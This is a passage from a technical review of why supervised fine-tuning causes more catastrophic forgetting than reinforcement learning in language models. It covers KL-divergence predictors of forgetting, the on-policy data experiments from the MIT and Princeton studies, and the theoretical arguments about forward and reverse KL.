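Training with 15 learning rates and saving checkpoints along the way produced about 500 models per method. Models trained with GRPO reached high accuracy on the digits while losing accuracy on clothing much more slowly than models trained with SFT on the fixed labels. The 0-or-1 labels and the four-label version also gave different trade-offs, even though every label in both was correct. How much a network forgets can therefore depend on which of several correct answers it learns.

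### Which measurements predicted forgetting

The team tested many possible predictors on these models. For each, they fitted a quadratic curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(base ‖ tuned) | 0.96 |
| KL(tuned ‖ base) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the answer distributions | 0.80 |
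| Squared-difference (L2) distance between them | 0.56 |
| Change in weights, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Change in weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Change in activations, L2 | 0.55 |
| Change in activations, L1 | 0.52 |

The team measured KL only on digit images, but it predicted forgetting on clothing images. When they plotted forgetting against KL(base ‖ tuned), the SFT and RL models fell on roughly the same curve, including the SFT models trained on each of the two sets of fixed labels. This is stronger evidence than a high R² within one method, because longer training and higher learning rates increase both KL and forgetting, so some correlation within a method is expected.

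Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did. Some networks changed a lot without forgetting, and others forgot after small changes. This weakens the case for methods such as elastic weight consolidation, which penalize changes to important weights, although Shenfeld and colleagues point out that elastic weight consolidation can also be seen as an approximate way of limiting KL. The relationship between forgetting and changes in activations, the network's internal signals, followed a different curve for each training method. The team also ruled out the sparsity of weight updates as an explanation, since it was a side effect of the number format in their runs.

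The difference between the two directions of KL is small (0.96 against 0.93). The experiment clearly shows that either direction predicts forgetting better than a measure of weight change does, but it gives only weak grounds for preferring KL(base ‖ tuned) in other settings.

The team also found the link between KL and forgetting within a run, as well as between finished models. At each training step, they calculated the direction of weight change that would increase the loss on clothing fastest. Steps that caused a larger change in KL on the digits tended to point more in that direction.

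In the language models, the same kind of fit gave an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker result to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and note that the errors of the fit average zero. This does not support their explanation, because the errors of any least-squares fit with a constant term average zero. The remaining 29% of the variation could come from noise or from something that KL does not capture.

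### Changing what SFT learns from

A good predictor need not be a cause. Two further experiments tested this by keeping SFT as the method and changing only the labels.

One experiment used SFT on oracle labels, the correct labels closest to the base network's answers. If forgetting depends on KL, this training should cause very little forgetting, even though the data are off-policy. It did cause very little, and it achieved a better trade-off between performance on digits and clothing than GRPO. SFT can therefore cause less forgetting than RL when trained on well-chosen labels.

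In the other, the team trained one network with RL, then trained a second with SFT to reproduce the first one's answers. Over a range of settings, the second network matched the first on both digits and clothing, within noise. The final distribution of answers evidently mattered more than whether SFT or RL had produced it.

These experiments are the best evidence that KL does more than correlate with forgetting, but both used the small image network. In language models, Chen and colleagues found that SFT on answers collected during an RL run caused only slightly more forgetting than the RL run itself.

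### Own samples or negative examples

RL might forget less because it learns from the model's own answers or because it lowers the probability of wrong ones. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Learns only from correct answers | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's own answers** | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| **Answers from other models** | SFT | SimPO |

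1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the model being trained and applies the SFT loss to the correct ones, ignoring the rest. SimPO trains on pairs of correct and wrong answers, and its loss falls as the correct answer becomes more probable relative to the wrong one. The experiment used the SFT examples as the correct answers and took the wrong ones from an external model.

1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, which both used the model's own answers, preserved more of its old abilities and reached the same chemistry accuracy with a smaller KL divergence from the base model. The team concluded that the difference came from on-policy data rather than negative examples.

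The top row of the table is weak evidence about the effect of negative examples. GRPO gives wrong answers a negative advantage through a subtraction. As the paper's appendix explains, this subtraction doesn't change the direction of the update on average and only reduces its noise. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce should therefore behave alike whether or not negative examples matter in general.

The comparison between SFT and SimPO does test whether negative examples help, and they did not. But these examples were another model's mistakes. Qwen might rarely have made them anyway, in which case penalizing them would do little to correct it. The experiment also covered only one task, and the team did not study methods that collect answers during training but learn from them after the model has changed.

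### Why reweighting stays close to the base model

The theoretical argument starts with a lemma about discarding wrong answers. Suppose a base model gives answer A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1, and only B and C are correct. If we sample from the model and discard every A, the remaining answers are 75% B and 25% C. The lemma is that this distribution has the smallest KL(tuned ‖ base) of all distributions with only correct answers.

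The reason is that this divergence splits into two parts. Let π₀ be the base model, S the set of correct answers, and q any distribution over S:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\log\frac{1}{\pi_0(S)}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)\big)$$

The first part depends only on how often the base model was right. Here it is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), and it is the same for every solution. The second part measures how far q departs from the base model's relative probabilities for the correct answers. It is zero only if B stays three times as likely as C.

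| Answers after training | B | C | KL(tuned ‖ base), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's answers, with A removed | 75% | 25% | 0.92 |
| Only B | 100% | 0% | 1.20 |
| Only C | 0% | 100% | 2.30 |

If a teacher always writes C, SFT moves the model towards the last row, where the answers are just as correct as in the first row but much further from what the model did before.

The theorem extends this to RL. It treats policy-gradient training, the family that includes REINFORCE and GRPO, as two alternating operations:

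$$q_t=\arg\min_{q\in P^*}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_t)\qquad\qquad \pi_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,\pi)$$

P* is the set of distributions that give only correct answers, and Π is the set of policies the model can represent. The first operation removes the current model's wrong answers, and the second finds the policy that best matches what is left. Under the theorem's conditions, repeating the two operations leads to the correct policy in Π with the smallest KL(tuned ‖ base). SFT has no similar guarantee, because its target comes from the teacher and does not depend on the base model.

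### Where the theorem falls short

A real training step is much smaller than the theorem's second operation, and this changes the outcome even in the example above. Suppose the model has one adjustable score per answer and converts these scores into probabilities. Policy-gradient training changes each score in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage. The mean reward is 0.4, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6. B's score rises in proportion to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and C's to 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

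B gains on C at every step, and with enough training only B remains. The model ends up at 1.20 nats rather than the 0.92 given by the theorem. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' analysis of RL without a KL penalty. The theorem allows for imperfect matching only if the errors add up to a finite total, and in this example they shrink too slowly for that.

The example still supports the broader claim, since B alone is much closer to the base model than C alone. It also suggests why the oracle labels did better than GRPO, which may have drifted towards some correct labels and away from others. ParityMNIST should keep that drift small because its base network starts with roughly equal probabilities for all the correct labels, whereas a language model usually has strong preferences among correct answers.

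In the main text, the theorem also requires the set of possible policies to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two possible policies is also possible. The proof in the appendix uses a related condition, that the policies form an exponential family. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not in general meet this condition, so RL may not reach the closest solution exactly. The proof also assumes that every policy gives each answer some probability and that at least one policy is always correct. These assumptions contradict each other if any wrong answer exists, so the result can only describe a limit that training approaches.

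Another apparent gap is that the theorem minimises KL(tuned ‖ base), whereas the best predictor of forgetting was KL(base ‖ tuned). This matters less than one might expect. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), a paper on the limits of self-distillation, splits the second direction in a similar way. If z is the base model's accuracy on a question and α the tuned model's, then:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=z\log\frac{z}{\alpha}+(1-z)\log\frac{1-z}{1-\alpha}+z\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0^{+}\,\|\,\pi^{+})+(1-z)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0^{-}\,\|\,\pi^{-})$$

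The plus sign marks the distribution among correct answers and the minus sign the distribution among wrong ones. For a given accuracy, the divergence is smallest when the model keeps its old relative probabilities within each group, which is the same solution as before. If the tuned model is right 99% of the time, keeping the three-to-one ratio of B to C gives a divergence of 2.09 nats, while answering C 98% of the time and B 1% gives 3.25. Minimizing the divergence in each direction can still give different policies when the model cannot represent the ideal one.

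The formula also shows why KL should be compared only between models with the same accuracy. If the model above improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy and keeps the ratio of B to C, its KL(base ‖ tuned) rises from 2.09 to 3.47 nats, because it has almost stopped giving answer A. Such a small improvement is unlikely to do that much more damage to other abilities, so *Denser ≠ Better* assumes the link between KL and forgetting only for models that do equally well on the new task.

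A harder problem with applying the argument to language models is that training on a distribution close to the base model does not guarantee that the trained model stays close to it. A developer can obtain the correct distribution closest to the base model by sampling from that model and discarding the wrong answers, so SFT on those samples should resemble SFT on the oracle labels. Chen and colleagues trained models this way and still found severe forgetting. Repeated passes through a limited sample may have taught the models those particular answers, which would move them away from the distribution the samples came from.

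### Graded rewards

The theorem assumes that an answer is either right or wrong. InstructGPT's reward model instead gave each answer a score, and the scores could all differ. Suppose A scores 0, B scores 1 and C scores 1.1. C is now the single best answer, so RL without a penalty would push the model toward giving only C, which is 2.30 nats from the base model and the same endpoint as SFT on C.

A weak KL penalty hardly changes this. With InstructGPT's default β of 0.02, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of C against B by exp(0.1/0.02), or about 148. C would receive about 98% of the probability, even though the base model gave B three times the probability of C and their scores differ by only a tenth of a point.

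InstructGPT's large losses on reading and translation therefore do not contradict the theorem, but they do limit its practical scope, because developers also use RL with learned scores to shape qualities such as helpfulness, which have no simple test of correctness. Such RL may move a model far from its starting point for a tiny gain in score, and training on the model's own answers does not prevent this.

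### How learning a preferred wording could cause errors

Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain why a larger shift on the new task disrupts older abilities. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the ParityMNIST result and proves that one mechanism can cause this disruption in a simple model.

In their model, there are two possible meanings and several ways to express each. "4" and "four", for example, are different wordings of the same answer. The model represents a prompt as a vector x, gives each wording a a score ⟨w_a, x⟩, and outputs the wording with the highest score. They split the weights into an average for the meaning and a deviation for the particular wording:

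$$\langle w_a,x\rangle=\langle\alpha,x\rangle+\langle\beta_a,x\rangle$$

Here α is the average over all wordings of that meaning, and β_a is how wording a differs from that average. For the same model and prompt, SFT and RL push the averages in the same direction but change β differently.

Suppose there are three wordings of a meaning, the model has no preference among them, and a teacher uses "four" 80% of the time. SFT then increases the deviation for "four". Part of that change lies along the average prompt of the new task, μ, and has nothing to do with which meaning is correct. For a learning rate η, this part is:

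$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left(0.8-\frac13\right)\mu\approx0.23\,\eta\,\mu$$

On an old prompt that points in a similar direction to μ, "four" gets a higher score whether or not it is the right answer. If the increase is large enough, "four" outscores every wording of the correct meaning. RL rewards all correct wordings equally, so a model that starts with no preference among them never develops one.

Liang and colleagues prove that, for some period of training, SFT must cause errors on an old task the model had mastered, while RL causes none. All of the teacher's examples are correct. The proof requires the new task's average prompt to be nonzero and the teacher's preference to be stronger for one meaning than for the other. It also uses the exact average update over all prompts, without the noise of real training.

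The result shows that learning a style can be enough to cause forgetting, but not that this is what causes it in large language models. In the proof, SFT makes errors on the new task as well as the old one, so the two methods do not perform equally well on the new task. The proof also assumes that the model starts with no preference among wordings, which is rarely true of real models.

### Tests in larger language models

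Other researchers have found a weaker link between KL and forgetting than the MIT team did. Chen and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.52 across their models and tasks. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the link on models that learned new facts from two sets of documents. KUP contains invented news reports that change facts about the world, and BioASQ contains biomedical texts. The table shows the correlation between KL on the new material and the loss on two older tests.

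| Model | Documents | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | KUP | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | KUP | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

The negative values would mean that models which moved further forgot less, but these results neither confirm nor refute the MIT finding. Padmanabhan and colleagues caution that each value rests on only six training runs. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of these does. BioASQ also caused less forgetting than KUP, which left less variation to predict, and the runs were not matched for how much they had learned.

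Their attempts to limit the divergence directly are also inconclusive. Adding a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning on KUP reduced Qwen's drop on IFEval from 14.9 points to 10.9, while lowering its score on the new facts by less than a point. With Llama, the same penalty increased the IFEval drop from 17.1 points to 20.4. If KL from the base model controls forgetting, a penalty should help whenever it reduces that KL, but adding a penalty to the training loss does not guarantee a lower KL.

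Padmanabhan and colleagues had more success with a method that uses KL as the main training loss. They split each document and gave the earlier sentences only to a frozen copy of the model. The model in training learned to match the copy's predictions for a later sentence without seeing the earlier ones. To compare this with ordinary fine-tuning, they chose a learning rate for each method that kept drops in scores on instructions, mathematics and code to about five points. On KUP, Qwen correctly answered 44.2% of the questions about the new facts with this method and 36.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. The MIT results suggest using a learning target that comes from the model itself, as this method does. It was not on-policy training, however, because the model did not write the training text.

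A single KL value cannot predict which abilities will suffer. In the same experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on KUP lowered Qwen's score by 25.4 points on MATH but only 1.4 on BBH, a broad set of reasoning problems, and raised it slightly on another reasoning test. The largest losses were in skills the model had acquired late in training. Across the seven tests, the more post-training had improved a score, the more fine-tuning tended to lower it, with a correlation between 0.83 and 0.98 for three of the four models and 0.56 for the other. A developer deciding which abilities to test after fine-tuning may learn more from the model's training history than from its KL.

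## The Princeton study: training on the model's own outputs

In October 2025, Chen and colleagues at Princeton reported the same contrast between SFT and RL as the MIT paper had a month earlier, using other models and tasks. They then removed parts of RL one at a time and concluded that its protection against forgetting comes from on-policy data. Training on answers sampled once from the base model did not reliably preserve old abilities, but resampling the answers at the start of each epoch largely did. Their theoretical explanation, which rests on the direction of the KL divergence each method minimises, is weaker than their experiments.

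### Four models and three new tasks

Chen and colleagues used chat versions of Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion weights, and of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion. They trained each model on one of three tasks. For IFEval, they took about 15,000 prompts from a public training set and kept 1,972 of them for testing. For MMLU, they used 12,000 questions for training and 2,042 for testing. The third task, Countdown, is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 22 from 3, 5 and 7 by calculating 3 × 5 + 7.

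After training a model on one task, the researchers tested it on the other two tasks, the MATH competition problems, and two safety tests. WildJailbreak covers attempts to trick a model into harmful answers, and WildGuardTest covers refusals of harmful requests. The prior-task drop is the average drop across these five tests.

They compared three methods, each run for two epochs:

- **SFT** on correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model
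- **Self-SFT**, in which the base model writes five answers to each prompt and then trains on all the correct ones
- **GRPO**, in which the current model writes five answers to each prompt as training proceeds, with a reward of 1 or 0 and a KL penalty of strength 0.05

The table shows gains and drops in percentage points for the two larger models. The team added REINFORCE, the algorithm from the MIT robot experiment, to test one explanation of the results.

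| | IFEval gain | IFEval drop | MMLU gain | MMLU drop | Countdown gain | Countdown drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2 | 27.8 | 11.1 | 38.5 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 | 7.7 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 14.6 | −0.2 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 | 2.9 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 11.9 | −0.1 |
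| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

With GRPO, Llama learned more on MMLU and Countdown than it did with SFT and lost nothing on prior tasks, so greater learning cannot explain SFT's larger drops in those two cases. The 38.5-point drop after SFT on MMLU would be about two thirds of the model's score before fine-tuning, which averaged 56.3% when Joshi and colleagues ran the same five prior tests. The comparison on IFEval is less even because both models gained about seven points more from SFT than from GRPO.

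SFT also made the models worse at ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's chat replies with GPT-4's, Llama 8B had a win rate of 41.6% before training. SFT on IFEval lowered it to 23.5%, SFT on MMLU to 11.6% and SFT on Countdown to zero. After RL, it stayed between 41.2% and 43.1%. Qwen 7B followed the same pattern, with its win rate falling from 36.5% to 0.4% after SFT on Countdown but only to 34.6% after RL.

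Countdown may exaggerate the contrast between SFT and RL. Joshi and colleagues noticed that the SFT answers the team released for it contain no reasoning, whereas the prompt in the RL runs included an instruction to think before answering. A model trained to reply with only an equation would be poor at conversation, and it would also do worse on the puzzles than a model that can work through them.

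The learning rate is a more serious concern. Chen and colleagues list a rate of 0.000005 for the larger models, but Joshi and colleagues took a rate ten times higher for Llama 8B from the released SFT training script. Joshi and colleagues later matched GRPO's gain on MMLU without forgetting, using SFT with a lower rate and smaller batches. The Princeton team did vary the rate for Self-SFT. At 0.0001, their default for the small models, Self-SFT learned the new task but forgot a lot. At 0.00001, it forgot less but did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even when they trained for ten epochs instead of two. They did not try any rate between these two.

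The RL result is consistent with a later experiment on different tasks. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports no catastrophic forgetting in instruction following, chat or general knowledge after training on programming problems with GRPO or a second on-policy method.

### Removing parts of RL

Unlike SFT, GRPO uses on-policy data, a KL penalty and an advantage. To find out which of these protects old abilities, Chen and colleagues ran GRPO without the penalty and compared it with REINFORCE, which has no advantage.

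GRPO reached a similar balance between gains on the new task and drops on other tasks with and without the KL penalty, except when Llama models trained on IFEval. The MIT team had also found little forgetting in RL without a penalty, and OpenAI could not restore InstructGPT's reading scores by strengthening its penalty. A KL penalty on new-task prompts is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent forgetting.

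With rewards of 1 and 0, REINFORCE learns only from correct answers, like the MIT team's 1–0 Reinforce. It usually learned less than GRPO, and on Countdown it raised Llama's score by only 7.5 points, compared with GRPO's 60.4. A small drop on prior tasks means little when a model has barely learned the new one, but Qwen's gains on Countdown were similar enough to compare REINFORCE fairly with SFT. REINFORCE gained 11.9 points and lost nothing on prior tasks, while SFT gained 10.4 and lost 29.2. REINFORCE did worst with Llama on IFEval, where it lost more than twice as much as GRPO for about the same gain.

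Chen and colleagues present these results as evidence against Lai and colleagues, who had attributed RL's protection against forgetting to how it calculates the advantage. Subtracting the average reward only reduces noise, so the main systematic difference between the two algorithms is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives some prompts more weight than others. The comparison therefore shows only that RL can preserve most old abilities without that reweighting.

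### How recent the answers must be

Self-SFT also trains on the model's own correct answers, but the model wrote them before training began. Training on these answers did not prevent forgetting. When Llama 1B trained on MMLU, it lost 34.6 points on prior tasks with Self-SFT, 28.9 with SFT on the larger model's answers, and 0.3 with GRPO. Self-SFT did reduce forgetting when Llama 1B trained on IFEval. The model lost 6.9 points with Self-SFT, compared with 26.2 with SFT and 1.6 with GRPO.

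The team then tried a compromise called Iterative-SFT. At the start of each epoch, the current model generates new answers and is then trained on the correct ones with SFT. They tested it on IFEval and MMLU with both Qwen models. Its new-task accuracy was about the same as SFT's or higher, and it caused at most mild forgetting.

Iterative-SFT could save developers a good deal of computation. In RL, training has to stop at every step to generate text, whereas Iterative-SFT generates all the answers for an epoch at once. It also needs no advantage estimates or KL penalty, so developers can use ordinary SFT software and only have to replace the data between epochs.

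Less training is unlikely to explain Iterative-SFT's smaller drop, because the team stopped SFT and Self-SFT after two epochs but continued Iterative-SFT until it had caught up with SFT on the new task. Self-SFT and Iterative-SFT are essentially the same in the first epoch, when the current model is still the base model. After that, Self-SFT repeats the same answers, while Iterative-SFT replaces them with new ones from an updated model. The smaller drop could therefore come from using the updated model or simply from avoiding repetition, which may teach a model particular wordings. To separate these effects, the team would have needed a control that drew new answers from the unchanged base model for every epoch.

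### A looser link with KL from the base model

Chen and colleagues also tested the MIT team's predictor of forgetting on their two small models. For each run, they estimated KL divergence from the base model on 100 examples from the new task.

| | IFEval KL | IFEval drop | MMLU KL | MMLU drop | Countdown KL | Countdown drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Self-SFT | 52.4 | 6.9 | 39.3 | 34.6 | 796.7 | 25.3 |
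| Llama 1B, SFT | 61.1 | 26.2 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 1254.7 | 24.2 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Self-SFT | 25.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 14.0 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT | 47.8 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

Across all 18 runs, the correlation between KL and the prior-task drop was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The curve fitted to the MIT team's language models explained 71%.

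Much of this weakness comes from pooling the three tasks. For each model and method, KL was at least 15 times as large on Countdown as on the other tasks, without a matching increase in forgetting. Llama's GRPO run on Countdown had a KL of 70.6 and lost nothing, while Qwen's Self-SFT run on MMLU had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14 points. Within each task, the published figures give correlations of 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. KL may therefore be useful only for comparing runs on the same task.

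Even these higher correlations are each based on six runs, and they mainly reflect that GRPO had both the lowest KL and the smallest drop every time. KL did not help rank the two kinds of SFT. In four of the six comparisons between SFT and Self-SFT, the model with the higher KL forgot less.

### Why mode-seeking training was expected to forget more

The experiments contradict a common expectation about KL divergence. SFT minimises the forward KL to the target, and RL with a penalty minimises the reverse KL to the target. Suppose the target distribution gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives any other answer. Two imperfect models show what each direction favours:

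| Model | Forward KL to the target | Reverse KL to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | infinite | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Spreads its answers evenly over A, B and eight wrong answers | ln 5 ≈ 1.61 | infinite |

Forward KL heavily penalizes a model for missing part of the target, so it favours "mode-covering" models, which cover the whole target even if they also make mistakes. A mode is a peak of a distribution. Reverse KL heavily penalizes answers outside the target, so it favours "mode-seeking" models, which keep to a part of the target they can match well. By this reasoning, SFT should preserve old behaviour, while RL should replace it with new behaviour.

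Chen and colleagues looked for an answer in simulations with one-dimensional Gaussian distributions. The desired distribution has an old peak at −3.0 with 75% of the probability and a new peak at 3.5 with the other 25%. Forward-KL training uses samples from the new peak, just as SFT uses examples of the new task. Reverse-KL training uses samples from the model itself. The researchers measured how much of each peak the model covered, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared the methods when coverage of the new peak had risen by 0.9.

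| Model | Starting position | Old coverage lost with forward KL | Old coverage lost with reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peak | −3.2 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Two peaks | −3.5 and 0.5 | 0.12 | almost none |

A model with one peak can reach the new behaviour only by giving up much of the old. Forward KL stretches the peak across both, so it keeps slightly more of the old behaviour than reverse KL does, as the usual reasoning predicts. With two peaks, reverse KL left one in place and moved the other to the new behaviour. Forward KL also moved the second peak there, but it took probability from the peak on the old behaviour. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model, which can already do many things, is more like the model with two peaks.

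The learning rate matters even in this simulation. With two peaks, forward KL caused forgetting at a learning rate of 0.15 but failed to learn the new peak at 0.01, the rate used for reverse KL. The team reports no rate in between. Reverse KL also began to lose the old peak when the model's second peak started four to six units from its destination instead of three.

The target of the reverse-KL runs is also unclear. It is the new peak in the main text and the full mixture of both peaks in the appendix. In the one-peak simulation, the target was presumably the new peak alone, because if it had been the mixture, moving to the new peak would have raised the reverse KL from about 0.3 to about 1.4. In the two-peak simulation, the target presumably included the old peak, because minimizing reverse KL to the new peak alone would have pulled both of the model's peaks towards it. If so, the two simulations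 differ in their targets as well as in the number of peaks.

### Where the old behaviour enters the proofs

In March 2026, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* turned the two-peak picture into theorems. Suppose the model already has both peaks exactly right, so that training can change only the weight w of the old one:

$$q_w(y)=w\,p_{\text{old}}(y)+(1-w)\,p_{\text{new}}(y)$$

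SFT on new data alone minimises KL(p_new ‖ q_w). If the peaks do not overlap, this divergence is ln(1/(1 − w)), where w is the weight on the old peak. It is 1.39 when w is 0.75 and reaches zero only when w is 0. The best fit to the new data therefore discards the old behaviour completely, even though the model can represent that behaviour perfectly.

Overlapping peaks give the same result. To keep the weight between 0 and 1, write it as w = 1/(1 + e^(−φ)) and let training adjust φ in small steps. Its rate of change is:

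$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{new}}}\!\left[\frac{w\,p_{\text{old}}(y)}{q_w(y)}\right]-w$$

The fraction is the probability that an answer came from the old peak, given the model's current weights. If the peaks are six standard deviations apart and w is 0.75, the fraction's average over new data is below 0.01. The right-hand side is then about −0.74 or lower, so w falls. The theorem shows that the right-hand side stays negative until w reaches zero.

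For RL, the proofs use reverse KL and a target that gives the old peak a chosen share α of the probability. The divergence is zero when the model matches this target, so the best weight for the old peak is α. Training also hardly moves an old peak that is already in the right place. How much it moves depends on the probability of mistaking an old answer for a new one. The bound on that probability is proportional to exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. Increasing δ from four to eight makes this factor about 400 times smaller.

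In these theorems, SFT and RL differ in both the direction of the KL divergence and the target. SFT minimises forward KL to a target with no old behaviour, while RL minimises reverse KL to a target that contains exactly the desired amount. Comparing the other two combinations of direction and target shows which difference matters. The table gives the best weight for the old peak in each case.

| Target | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
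|---|---|---|
| New peak only | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture with a share α of old behaviour | α | α |

The paper's finding on replay in SFT is the result for forward KL with the mixture as the target. Reverse KL to the new peak alone reaches zero only when the model puts all its probability on that peak, a case that a more general theorem in the appendix covers. In this model, whether the old behaviour survives depends only on the target, and the direction of the KL does not change the final weight. When the target is the mixture and the peaks do not overlap, an old peak that is already correct also stays in place under either direction.

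The contrast in the proofs would still be relevant if real SFT and RL had such different targets. SFT data often do cover only the new task, and RL with a penalty does aim at a reweighted version of the base model. But how much old behaviour remains in that version depends on the reward. The appendix builds the desired share into the reward, which is higher for answers that the base model gives less often than desired.

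A real reward usually just marks answers as right or wrong. Suppose the old peak has 75% of the base model's probability, its answers earn 0 and answers from the new peak earn 1. With the penalty strength of 0.05 that Chen and colleagues used, the RL target gives the old peak a weight of:

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75+0.25\,e^{1/0.05}}\approx 6\times10^{-9}$$

Training toward this target removes the old peak almost as completely as SFT on new data does. The same paper proves a similar result for TTT-Discover, a method that trains a model while it searches for a solution to one hard problem. If answers from the new peak receive higher rewards, the old peak's weight goes to zero unless the penalty for moving away from the starting model is strong enough.

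Without a penalty, the reverse-KL argument does not apply at all. It rests on an identity for the quantity that RL maximises, where π₀ is the base model, π* is the RL target and Z is the constant that makes the target's probabilities sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z$$

The identity requires β to be greater than zero. When β is zero, the objective is just the average reward, so every policy that always answers correctly scores equally well. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* makes the same point but adds that sampling from the current model still favours solutions close to the base model. In most of the Princeton runs, GRPO preserved old abilities about as well without a KL penalty as with one, so reverse KL to a target cannot be the main explanation for those results.

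On-policy sampling can also fail when the target is right. If the old peak has only 1% of the model's probability, a batch of 64 samples contains no old answers about 53% of the time, and the update then reflects only new behaviour. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* proposes replay as a remedy. Drawing a tenth of the samples from old data reduces that chance to about 0.06%, and reweighting the samples keeps the average update the same.

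Fine-tuning on a new task normally leaves out examples of old tasks. A model that trains on Countdown, for example, gets only Countdown prompts, whether it learns by SFT or RL, and neither method's target covers its answers to mathematics problems or harmful requests. Any damage to those answers is a side effect of changing weights that all tasks share. The two-peak model treats old and new behaviour as two possible answers to a single prompt and has separate parameters for the position of each peak, so it cannot explain why training on a model's own recent answers causes less of this damage.

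## Explanations in the reward, the weights and the circuits

The MIT and Princeton teams both concluded that RL forgets less because it is on-policy. Other researchers have looked for the cause in how rewards scale each update, how few weights change, and which attention heads a model keeps using. Among these accounts, the strongest evidence comes from a study of jigsaw puzzles, which also suggests that the training data is the cause. The small number of changed weights was largely a rounding effect, and the evidence from attention heads is still limited.

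### Updates that depend on the reward

Two months before the MIT paper appeared, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared SFT and RL in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which accepts images and text, on seven sets of questions about images, one after another, with topics including school science, geometry and pathology. SFT used each dataset's reference answers. In RL, a correct answer earned 90% of the reward and the required format earned the other 10%.

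The team tried GRPO and two other RL algorithms, which calculate the advantage differently. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. ReMax subtracts the reward of the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token. In the table, forgetting is the average gap between a task's best accuracy during training and its accuracy at the end. The training didn't include MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, or MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

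| | Base model | SFT | SFT, all tasks at once | GRPO | RLOO | ReMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the seven tasks | 49.5 | 54.0 | 62.9 | 60.0 | 59.6 | 53.9 |
| Forgetting, in points | | 10.4 | | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| MMMU | 52.1 | 40.1 | 47.8 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 48.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.5 | 30.6 | 33.2 | 48.3 | 45.1 | 35.4 |

SFT lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 14.3 points even when the model trained on all seven tasks at once, so most of that loss did not come from learning the tasks in sequence. RL did not always prevent such losses, and training with the RL method ReMax lowered the same score by 12.1 points.

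The comparison is uneven because SFT used a learning rate ten times that of RL, and GRPO learned much less on the pathology questions, one of the last tasks. SFT raised accuracy on them from 21.8% to 62.2%, while GRPO reached only 41.3%.

Removing GRPO's KL penalty hardly changed the average over the seven tasks, although training became unstable and the team had to restart it several times. Removing the instruction to reason before answering also made little difference. Lai and colleagues therefore looked for an explanation in the advantage. In the original version of the paper, they argued that RL makes smaller changes to the weights that matter for old tasks, and that the variance of the rewards scales these changes.

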